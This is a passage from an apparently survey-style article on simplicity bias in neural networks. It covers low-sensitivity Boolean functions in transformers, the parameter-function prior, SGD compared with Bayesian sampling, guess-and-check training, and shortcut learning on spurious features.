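In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the truth table of random ten-bit functions, and the networks filled in the rest to give less sensitive functions than the originals. They then trained new transformers on the full tables of both the original and the less sensitive functions, and those that fitted the less sensitive ones ended in flatter minima. If gradient descent tends towards flat regions, as the hidden penalties from large steps suggest, it should favour low sensitivity. The theorem, however, describes only the loss landscape and not the path of training. It also covers only encoders,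 in which every token can attend to every other, whereas most language models let tokens attend only to earlier ones.

A scratchpad removes the obstacle by letting the model write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, instead of giving the full parity in one step. Each new answer depends on only two bits, the next input bit and the previous answer, so its sensitivity stays bounded as the input grows. Transformers that Hahn and Rofin trained this way had low sharpness even at about 300 bits. The benefit of a scratchpad matches Kim and Suzuki's theorem that intermediate labels make parities easy to learn.

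In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) strengthened the result by counting inputs with sensitivity zero, where no single bit flip changes the output. They proved that a transformer with random weights, if wide enough for its depth, almost surely has many such inputs at every sufficiently large length. Parity has none, so in this limit the set of weights that compute it has zero volume. The same is true of sparse parities and of the function that copies the first bit, even though the copying function's average sensitivity is only 1.

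Transformers nevertheless learn the first-bit function reliably at moderate lengths, so the theorem doesn't predict well what they can learn in practice. The proof also leaves out the small constant that prevents division by zero in layer normalization. Kövér and colleagues show that, with this constant included, a transformer with bounded weights can't compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin on arbitrarily long inputs. Majority differs from the other functions because flipping a single bit doesn't change its output on most inputs. They conjecture that majority fills a positive volume.

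### When noise hides the true rule

A network that tolerates wrong labels may not tolerate errors in its inputs. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped each bit with probability p. They trained networks on the noisy strings and tested them on clean ones.

Noise can make a simpler rule the best one. Suppose the label is the AND of three bits, and noise flips each bit with probability p = 0.3. If the noisy input is 111, the original was also 111 with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34, and any other noisy input makes an original of 111 even less likely. The best guess is therefore always 0. This constant rule has sensitivity 0, while the AND of three bits has average sensitivity 0.75.

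Noise multiplies the coefficient of a product of s bits by (1 − 2p)^s. With p = 0.2, single bits keep 60 percent of their coefficient, while products of four bits keep 13 percent. The best rule for noisy inputs takes the sign of this weakened expansion. For a random function of many bits, this rule has an average sensitivity of about 0.34n, compared with 0.5n for the original function. Parity has only one term, so weakening it doesn't change the sign, and the true rule remains the best one. The true rule also remains best for majority over an odd number of bits. On such majorities, with 2,000 training examples and moderate noise, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs.

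On 3,200 random functions that depended on at least five of ten bits, however, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but generally failed to learn the true function when it differed from the best rule for noisy data. Any learner that minimizes its loss on noisy data should prefer the rule that predicts those data better, so this isn't yet evidence of a simplicity bias.

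Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a function where the two rules were almost equally accurate on noisy data. The function they chose depends on 8 of 14 bits and outputs 1 when exactly three or four of those 8 are 1. With p = 0.2, the best rule for noisy inputs also outputs 1 when two of them are 1. This rule has an average sensitivity of about 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the true function, but it is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate on noisy inputs, at about 62 percent. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule, while LSTMs memorized the training data. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range.

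The loss still slightly favoured the less sensitive rule, so the simplicity bias may not be the whole explanation. The two rules were also usually the same when p was below about 0.1, and real datasets may contain less noise than that. Peters and colleagues suggest that errors in text could make arithmetic harder for language models to learn, but they tested only functions of bits.

### Transformers and feedforward networks on noisy parities

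*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with plain feedforward networks on data containing one or more parities. Each parity covered half of a block of d bits, so parities in larger blocks were harder to find. The noise flipped labels, not input bits. Transformers were more robust to noise and overfitted less, but they had difficulty learning parities in large blocks, even when these predicted the label well and data were plentiful. Feedforward networks kept improving with more data.

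More data could even make transformers worse. In one comparison, test accuracy fell when Paren doubled the network's width and training steps and increased the training set from 8,000 to 240,000 examples. With batches of 256, the smaller run passed through its data 320 times and the larger one only about 21 times. Training accuracy was also low on large datasets, which suggests slow optimization rather than overfitting. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the dataset, the effect weakened but didn't disappear.

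Paren attributes the differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the feedforward networks, and only the transformers were trained with dropout and weight decay. These explicit regularizers could explain some of the transformers' tolerance of noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

### Can one set of biases suit many tasks?

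If a bias helps on some tasks and hurts on others, each task might benefit from a different architecture. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, tested this by replacing a transformer's fixed nonlinear functions, including the softmax in attention, with adjustable curves. They fitted the curves to held-out data from one task, froze them, and trained the weights from scratch on the same task or another.

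On algorithmic tasks, the tuned architectures learned faster and generalized better. For four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, training converged two to three times as fast as with a standard transformer. These gains rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, except closely related ones such as addition with the digits reversed. On an unrelated task, many of the tuned architectures did worse than the standard one.

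On English text and computer code, the gains were smaller but transferred much better between datasets. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers suit natural language better than code, and suit algorithmic tasks poorly. These comparisons measure accuracy and learning speed, so they don't show whether the tuned architectures favour more sensitive functions. Each set of curves was also specific to one narrow task, and it is still unknown whether curves fitted to several tasks at once could keep the gains.

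## The parameter-function map and the source of the bias

Some of the biases described so far exist before training starts. Transformers with random weights, for example, mostly compute low-sensitivity functions. If most settings of the weights give simple functions, an optimizer with no bias of its own would tend to find simple solutions.

### The prior over functions

The parameter-function map maps each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. The prior P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. These weights usually come from the distribution practitioners use for initialization.

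A perceptron with two input bits is small enough to work out by hand. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. If both weights come from the same distribution, symmetric around zero, the prior is:

| Weights | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | P(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0000 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | 0111 | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0011 | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0010 | 1/8 |
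| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0101 | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0100 | 1/8 |

The other ten functions of two bits, including parity, have probability zero.

Now suppose someone draws random weights again and again until the network fits a training set S. Researchers call this guess and check. It ends at a function f that fits S with probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

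where P(S) is the total prior of all functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule, and P(f | S) is the posterior. If the only training example is the input 11 with label 1, three functions fit, and their priors add up to ½. Guess and check then returns 0111 half the time and each of 0011 and 0101 a quarter of the time. Among functions that fit, the posterior has exactly the same preferences as the prior.

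### Why likely functions have short descriptions

Information theory links P(f) to Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program that outputs f. An efficient code gives likely functions short codewords, of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits each. A program that contains a description of the network and of the weight distribution can compute all the probabilities, reconstruct the code and decode any codeword. The codeword and this program together therefore describe f, so K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus the length of the program. Rearranging gives an upper limit on P(f). Valle Pérez and colleagues use a more general version,

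P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

in which a compression estimate replaces K(f), and a and b depend on the network but not on f.

The bound is informative only if the network and the weight distribution have much shorter descriptions than f does. Many settings of the weights must also give the same function, since otherwise P(f) can't vary much. Even then, the bound doesn't prove that a bias exists, because a network that computed all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits with equal probability would also satisfy it. The bound also doesn't guarantee that a simple function is likely. Parity has a short program, but its prior probability could still be tiny. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite statistical arguments that most randomly sampled outputs should lie close to the bound, but these don't establish whether any particular function does.

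They tested the prediction by sampling up to 10¹⁰ settings of the weights for a ReLU network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The function in position r of the ranking by frequency had a probability of about

1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸),

which is 1.1 percent for the most common function. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Valle Pérez and colleagues conclude that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude, but most of this range is an extrapolation, because 10¹⁰ samples can't measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰.

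The choice of weight distribution made little difference. Likely functions also had small Boolean formulas and low sensitivity, so the experiment doesn't establish which kind of simplicity the prior favours. For a larger test, the team gave a four-layer convolutional network random weights and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings had fewer images close to a decision boundary.

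### How strong the bias has to be

There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so complex functions outnumber simple ones. If P(f) falls as 2^(−0.8K), a given function of complexity 20 is about 10²⁴ times as likely as a given function of complexity 120. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of complexity 120, so random weights are about a million times as likely to give a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 20. The two groups have the same total probability only if P(f) falls as 2^(−K).

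Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, compared non-chaotic and chaotic networks. Changing the weight scale hardly affects the prior of a ReLU network, so they used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units. When the weights are small, tanh is nearly linear and similar inputs stay similar. When the weights are large, each layer amplifies small differences between inputs, and the network becomes chaotic. They drew 10⁸ networks from Gaussian distributions, with weight standard deviations from 1 to 8.

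With a standard deviation of 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, complex functions had most of the total probability, even though each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they fitted every label, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with large initial weights made far more errors than those with small ones. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the most common solution from small initial weights was simpler. On very complex targets, both kinds did poorly. A learner that picked at random among all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the data did no better than chance on any target.

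In another comparison, the team discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. As long as the limit was no lower than the target's complexity, it hardly affected the networks with small initial weights. The unbiased learner's error grew steadily as the limit rose, because the learner could then choose more complex functions.

Larger initial weights also change how training proceeds, for example by pushing it towards the kernel regime, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. But Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained functions without simulating training. They multiplied the prior at each level of complexity by an estimate of how likely functions of that complexity were to fit the data. The predictions reproduced the main trends at both weight scales.

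So not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes 2024 work by Teney and others, in which most of a network's weight space corresponds to functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. In a follow-up cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney's group attributes the simplicity bias to ReLU activations. The bias of ReLU networks was close to optimal for image classification but less suitable for tasks such as learning from tabular data. The complexity a network is biased toward can depend on the activation function and, for tanh, on the scale of the weights.

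### A bias with a proof

For one kind of simplicity, the existence of a bias has a proof that doesn't use Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, count the number t of inputs on which a function outputs 1. The entropy of the function is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p = t/2ⁿ.

The entropy of a Boolean function is 0 if the function is constant and 1 if half of its outputs are 1. "Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy" proved that for a perceptron with n input bits, no threshold and symmetrically distributed weights, the number of inputs mapped to 1, t, takes each value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

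To see why, fix the sizes of the weights and let only their signs vary. For each bit with a negative weight, swap the roles of 0 and 1. The weighted sum is then the total size of the weights whose bits are now 1, minus the total size N of the negative weights. So t is the number of subsets of the weights whose sizes add up to more than N. Each choice of signs makes a different subset negative, and N is that subset's total. If no two subsets have the same total, the 2ⁿ choices of signs give each value of t exactly once. With sizes 3 and 1, for example, N can be 0, 1, 3 or 4, and t is then 3, 2, 1 or 0, respectively. Since all choices of signs are equally likely, so are all values of t.

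With seven bits, the constant function 0 is the only function with t = 0, so it has the full probability of 1/128. Seven functions share the 1/128 for t = 1, and far more should share it for each value of t near 64. On average, a single low-entropy function is therefore more likely than a single high-entropy one.

Mingard and colleagues also proved that in infinitely wide networks, each additional ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards low entropy, whatever the inputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the hidden vectors for different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and the network increasingly gives them all the same output.

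Entropy is a crude measure of simplicity. Parity and the function that copies the first bit both output 1 on half of the inputs, so they have the same entropy. The researchers often found a further bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity among perceptron functions with the same t, but they did not prove this bias, and its strength depended on the weight distribution.

### SGD compared with Bayesian sampling

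None of this shows that training follows the prior. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether SGD reaches each function about as often as guess and check would. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, and stopped as soon as it fitted them all. They repeated the training a million times from different initial weights and identified each trained function by how it classified 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ different functions.

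Guess and check would take impractically long with 10,000 training examples, so the researchers used a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide random network with a joint normal distribution. They could condition this distribution on the training labels with a formula, without searching. They then drew a million samples from the conditioned distribution.

SGD had an average test error of 1.88 percent, and the Gaussian process 1.61 percent. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Gaussian process samples, and the two probabilities of a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The functions that SGD shared with infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime accounted for only 65.8 percent of the SGD runs. The correlation between optimizer and Gaussian process also held for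 convolutional networks on clothing images and for an LSTM on film reviews, and for Adam as well as SGD.

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map is the main source of the bias and that the choice of optimizer is a secondary influence. However, the match is less remarkable than the figure of 10³⁰ functions suggests. They found that the probability of misclassifying several images was close to the product of the probabilities for each one, so matching the probabilities of functions is largely a matter of matching how difficult each of 100 images is. The comparison also relies on an approximation that is exact only at infinite width, so it might miss an advantage that SGD has in finite networks.

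### Guessing the weights

Guess and check is feasible when there are very few training examples. An unbiased learner would need about 2ᵐ guesses to fit m binary labels, which is 65,536 for 16 examples and 4.3 billion for 32. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues used guess and check and other gradient-free methods on such small problems, and reached test accuracy comparable to SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions that generalize well fill much more of the low-loss region of weight space than solutions that don't. If so, almost any method that fits the data would find one that generalizes well.

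Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of this result to the way Chiang and colleagues initialized SGD. They had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. This makes the outputs so large that the loss is almost zero as soon as the network fits the data, so the gradients vanish and SGD stops with a small margin. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without bias terms doesn't change which class it predicts. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell 0 from 7 using 16 MNIST images:

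| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard initialization | 96.3% |

They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. Although these networks already fit the training data, further training improved test accuracy for almost all of them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all methods that fit the data do about equally well.

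The choice of normalization also confounds comparisons across widths. Chiang and colleagues compared networks whose losses were similar after dividing the outputs by the product of the layers' norms, and found that guess and check worked better in wider networks. But this product is a poor guide to how steep the function is, especially across different widths. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the largest slope they measured on the data, guess and check got worse with width at a given normalized loss. Test accuracy, which requires no choice of normalization, improved with width for SGD but stayed about the same for guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD.

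More depth lowered the test accuracy of guess and check, and either lowered that of SGD or made little difference. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture. They also found that random weights fitted the training labels less often in deeper networks, which they interpret as a sign of more complex functions. The 2019 theorem of Mingard and colleagues suggests that fits could instead be rarer because deeper random networks give the same answer to most inputs, which makes them less likely to fit a training set that contains both classes.

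### Width and depth in matrix factorization

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied how well guess and check on a matrix factorization recovers a low-rank matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries. They proved that it fails when the factors are wide enough. For linear, tanh and other antisymmetric activations, as the width k grows, the chance that a guess fitting the training data recovers the matrix approaches what it would be without any training data. For Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

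If a 2 × 2 matrix is the product of a 2 × k and a k × 2 matrix and k = 1, it has rank 1, so any three nonzero entries determine the fourth. If k is large, each entry is a sum of many random terms, and the four entries become nearly independent. Fitting three of them then gives almost no information about the fourth. Gradient descent doesn't have this problem when it starts near zero, because it tends towards low rank. An earlier theorem guarantees that it recovers the matrix with linear factorizations of depth two, under suitable conditions on the measurements. Gradient descent therefore generalizes in wide matrix factorization, where guessing provably doesn't.

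Depth has the opposite effect. As more random matrices are multiplied together, the largest singular value of the product increasingly dominates the others, so the product approaches rank 1. If the target also has rank 1 and the measurements roughly preserve the length of low-rank matrices, nearly every guess that fits the measurements must be close to the target. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of failure shrinks at least as fast as 1/d for a linear factorization of depth d, provided each guess is rescaled to a fixed overall size. Experiments on 5 × 5 matrices of rank 1 with 15 measurements showed both effects, including with Leaky ReLU activations, which neither theorem covers.

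Whether depth helps depends on how well the prior matches the target. In matrix recovery they match, because products of many random matrices have low rank and so does the matrix to be recovered. Peleg and Hein's image tasks had no such match by design, which may be why depth hurt there. The theorem about width fixes how closely a guess must fit the data and then lets the width grow, so it does not rule out that guessing could succeed at any given width if the required fit were close enough.

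### What changes with more data

The experiments that supported guessing as a good model of SGD used 10,000 training examples, while those that counted against it used at most 32. Pakman and colleagues looked at the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They used small convolutional networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, so the volume of a region is the number of weight settings in it.

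Sampling such networks at random would almost never produce one that fits 600 examples. The researchers used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count rare states. It flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a rarer combination, and accepts a move to a more common one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two estimates. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes the algorithm less likely to return to it. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, it repeats the process with smaller increases to the estimates.

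Among the settings that fit all the training data, one narrow range of test accuracy contained nearly all the volume. This is the accuracy guess and check would almost certainly reach. The table shows by how many percentage points full-batch gradient descent, using Adam, exceeded it:

| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, basic | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
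| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, basic | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. They cite another group's study of larger datasets, where the typical solution was often at least as good as SGD's.

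The trend is clear from 30 to 300 examples but less clear after that. With small batches, the gap grew slightly from 300 to 600 examples in three of the six cases. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach perfect accuracy. For the basic network on MNIST, guessing would make 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Unlike practical networks, the ones tested did not have continuous weights, and none was close to the size of a modern language model.

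### From a likely function to a correct one

Even if training does follow the prior, a preference for simple functions is useful only if the right answer is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to good predictions. They add that whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, since a change of encoding can make a short description long. The classical guarantees avoid this problem because a small class of complicated functions has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

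A guarantee does exist for functions with a high prior. Suppose a target function f* gives the correct label for every input, and guess and check finds a function that fits m independent examples. Any function with an error rate above ε fits all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The target always fits, so P(S) is at least P(f*). By Bayes' rule, the chance of ending with an error rate above ε, averaged over training sets, is therefore at most

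(1 − ε)ᵐ / P(f*).

To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln(1/P(f*)) + ln(1/δ)).

The number of examples thus grows only with the logarithm of 1/P(f*). For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, a target with a prior of one in a million needs about 84 examples. A seven-bit function with a prior of 2⁻¹²⁸ needs about 459, more than the 128 entries in its truth table. Pakman and colleagues credit arguments of this kind to 2024 papers by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and others.

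The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it could explain how an enormous network generalizes from few examples. But it assumes that the labels contain no noise, the network can compute the target exactly, and the target's prior isn't too small. The last assumption supplies what Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing from appeals to simplicity. The bound depends on the target's prior P(f*), not its Kolmogorov complexity K(f*), so a prior that favoured complicated functions would give them the same guarantee. Simplicity doesn't ensure a strong guarantee either, because Kolmogorov complexity only sets an upper limit on P(f), and a simple target can still have a low prior.

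Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related bound in which P(S) takes the place of P(f*). With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, the average error of guess and check satisfies

−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

P(S) depends only on the training data and the network, so one can estimate it without knowing the target's prior. With 10,000 examples in two classes and δ = 0.05, even a P(S) of 10⁻⁴³⁴ limits the error to about 10 percent. For random labels, P(S) is typically no more than about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the limit rises to 50 percent, the same as chance. The bound can therefore distinguish true labels from random ones on the same network, unlike a bound based only on the number of weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(S) with Gaussian processes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their bounds followed the true error fairly closely.

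Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that bounds of this general type are tight only when the data suit the prior, so they still rely on an assumption about the problem. Measuring P(S) can show that a dataset suits a network, but not why. The bound also applies to SGD only to the extent that SGD samples solutions in proportion to the prior. SGD doesn't do this in wide matrix factorizations, where gradient descent succeeds although guessing does no better than chance.

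## Spurious features and behaviour outside the training distribution

If nearly all the water birds in a training set appear in front of water, a classifier can do well by recognizing the water, but it will then fail on a duck in a field. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut. Training loss can be low whether the network has learned to recognize birds or backgrounds. A preference for simple functions leads to the wrong rule whenever the shortcut is simpler than the correct rule.

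### Networks that used only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly but some are simpler than others. One dataset has 50 input coordinates, and a coordinate counts as simpler if a classifier needs fewer thresholds on it to separate the classes. The first coordinate needs one threshold, because all the positive examples lie above zero and all the negative ones below. Each of the other 49 needs four, because the classes alternate over five separate intervals, or slabs.

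To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all 49 others at once had no effect on the predictions and hardly changed the network's confidence. Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and GRUs (a type of recurrent network) all gave the same results. A wide network still did not use the slabs even with 249 of them. But when the researchers removed the simple coordinate, the same networks learned the slabs perfectly from the same number of examples.

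Each image in one test had an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 0 always paired with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4 percent accuracy on the photographs alone.

Networks used the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In another dataset, the simple coordinate was uninformative for one example in ten, so a classifier using it alone could reach at most 95 percent accuracy, while each slab coordinate allowed 100 percent. Fully connected networks ignored the slabs and reached 94 to 95 percent on test data. Their training accuracy was above 98 percent, so they must have memorized many of the uninformative examples. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't change these results.

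Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer and a dataset with one simple coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and d − 2 noise coordinates. After a constant number of steps, the weights on the simple coordinate are larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly √d. This is probably because early gradients depend mostly on differences between class means, which provide little information about the slab coordinate. In that coordinate, one class sits at 0 and the other is split evenly between −1 and 1, so both have mean zero.

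These networks also have a much smaller margin than they could have. A classifier that combined d equally reliable features would have a margin proportional to √d, and an attacker would have to disturb many features to change its prediction, but an attacker could fool the trained networks by disturbing just one. On the combined images, one fixed perturbation fooled the network on most inputs, and 99.3 percent of it fell on the digit. The margin theorems for homogeneous networks don't rule this out, because they guarantee only that training converges to a stationary point of the margin problem.

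### A few directions, and features that fade

The theorem of Shah and colleagues concerns data that a linear classifier can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, removed this restriction for two-layer networks that start from very small weights. While the output is still close to zero, the hidden units don't affect one another. A unit with weights in direction v grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the size of

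G(v) = ½ · average of y · max(0, v · x),

and it turns towards a direction where G has a maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of its output weight.

Suppose the examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have label +1, and those at (0, 1) and (0, −1) have label −1. No straight line separates the classes. For this data, G(v) = ⅛(|v₁| − |v₂|), which is largest in absolute value along the four axis directions and zero halfway between them. Units that line up with an axis early soon grow much larger than the rest, however many units the network has. In a simulation with 4,096 units, almost all ended up along these directions, and the few exceptions had small weights.

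Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that this clustering occurs early in training on general datasets, for a slightly smoothed version of ReLU. They also proved that the clustering lasts until the end of training for data like the four-point example, assuming that a network with four units converges as expected, which it did in simulations. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies shortcuts in a problem of the same kind.

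The theory suggests that training to a very low loss could make a network harder to finetune. After the simple features classify the training data perfectly, they keep growing, so the other features become small by comparison. To test this, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 on stacked images from all ten classes, with each digit always paired with the same kind of object. They then paired digits and objects at random and trained a linear classifier on the network's last-layer features to recognize the objects.

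The linear classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45 percent, compared with around 90 percent for a network trained on the photographs alone. With light regularization, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularization, accuracy didn't fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times as large. The network had therefore kept the information about objects, but in features of much smaller magnitude. Whether longer training does harm may depend on the finetuning method, and training a linear classifier on fixed features is only a limited form of finetuning.

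### Choosing a feature by description length

Marty and colleagues treat the choice between features as data compression. Their idealized learner picks the model that minimizes

bits to describe the model + N × excess bits per example,

where N is the number of training examples. The excess is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

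Suppose a shortcut costs 100 bits and has an excess of 0.10, while a robust rule costs 600 bits and has an excess of 0.02. The robust rule costs 500 bits more but saves 0.08 bits per example, so it pays off once N exceeds 500/0.08 = 6,250. Now add a third rule, which works out where each example came from and exploits patterns specific to that source. If it costs 2,600 bits and has no excess, it replaces the robust rule at N = 2,000/0.02 = 100,000:

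| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Source-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **200** | 620 | 2,600 |
| 6,250 | **725** | **725** | 2,600 |
| 50,000 | 5,100 | **1,600** | 2,600 |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | **2,600** | **2,600** |
| 1,000,000 | 100,100 | 20,600 | **2,600** |

The learner is therefore robust only within a window. More data first removes the shortcut and later makes a less robust rule worthwhile.

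Marty and colleagues looked for both transitions in a version of Colored MNIST, where the task is to decide whether a digit is at least 5. In the first experiment, the shape of the digit determined the label, and its colour matched the label 75 percent of the time. Small networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many.

In the second experiment, 15 percent of the labels disagreed with the digit. Half of the images used one colour code and half the opposite code, so colour alone gave no information. A watermark at the edge of each image showed which code applied, so colour and watermark together gave the label exactly, but using the watermark required memorizing 100 random patterns. As the dataset grew, the networks at first relied more on the digit, then stopped using it and relied on the watermark instead, which made them less robust to a change in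 the watermarks.

Across experiments with different noise levels and numbers of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts sudden switches, but the observed ones were gradual. Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's description length by prequential coding, using networks trained on one feature at a time. The experiments therefore show that the speed at which a network learns each feature on its own predicts which one it will use when both are present, but not that the chosen rule is short in any sense independent of the network. Because the method requires so much retraining, they used only networks with two hidden layers of 256 units.

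The account could also explain the noisy simple feature in Shah and colleagues' data. That feature leaves one label in ten undetermined, so its excess is 0.1 bits. On their own, the slabs save a full bit per example compared with guessing, but only 0.1 bits when the simple feature is available. An ideal compressor would therefore need roughly ten times as many examples before the slabs were worth learning. If networks behave like this compressor, they should switch to the slabs with enough data.

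### Ease of extraction

Networks can also prefer one feature to another when neither is simpler. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated 100-dimensional inputs by adding two features, each a number multiplied by a fixed random direction, and made one feature more available by scaling it up. Both features are linear in the input, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure.

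When both features were 90 percent predictive, networks relied more on the larger one than the statistically optimal classifier did. When a less predictive feature was scaled up enough, they relied more on it than on a more predictive one. This bias grew with network depth and was larger with ReLU or tanh units than in linear networks, which were nearly unbiased.

This is evidence against explaining shortcuts by the shape of the decision boundary, but not against every kind of simplicity bias. A larger feature needs smaller weights to produce the same output, so a bias towards small norms would favour it. The linear models are probably unaffected by this bias because the classes overlap, so the logistic loss has a single optimum. Scaling a feature changes the weights at this optimum but not the predictions. A nonlinear network can fit the same examples in many more ways, so its bias has more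 influence.

Hermann and colleagues also proved, using an approximate kernel for wide two-layer networks, that ReLU networks favour the more available of two equally predictive features, while linear networks don't. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) defines availability for real datasets by how well a label aligns with the top eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel. A wide network learns better-aligned labels faster.

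In images, the size of an object can make it more available. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and a ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape's colour even when it was less predictive. They also trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved recognition of birds on the wrong background.

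Paren notes that other researchers define an easy feature as one of low frequency, or as one that a linear classifier can decode from the untrained network. These definitions often pick out the same features, so observing a preference for backgrounds or textures doesn't establish which property causes it.

### Remedies

Shah and colleagues found that two common methods for improving robustness did not get networks to use the complex features. In ensembles of separately trained networks, every member relied on the same simple feature. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed inputs, increased the margin somewhat, but only by combining several simple features.

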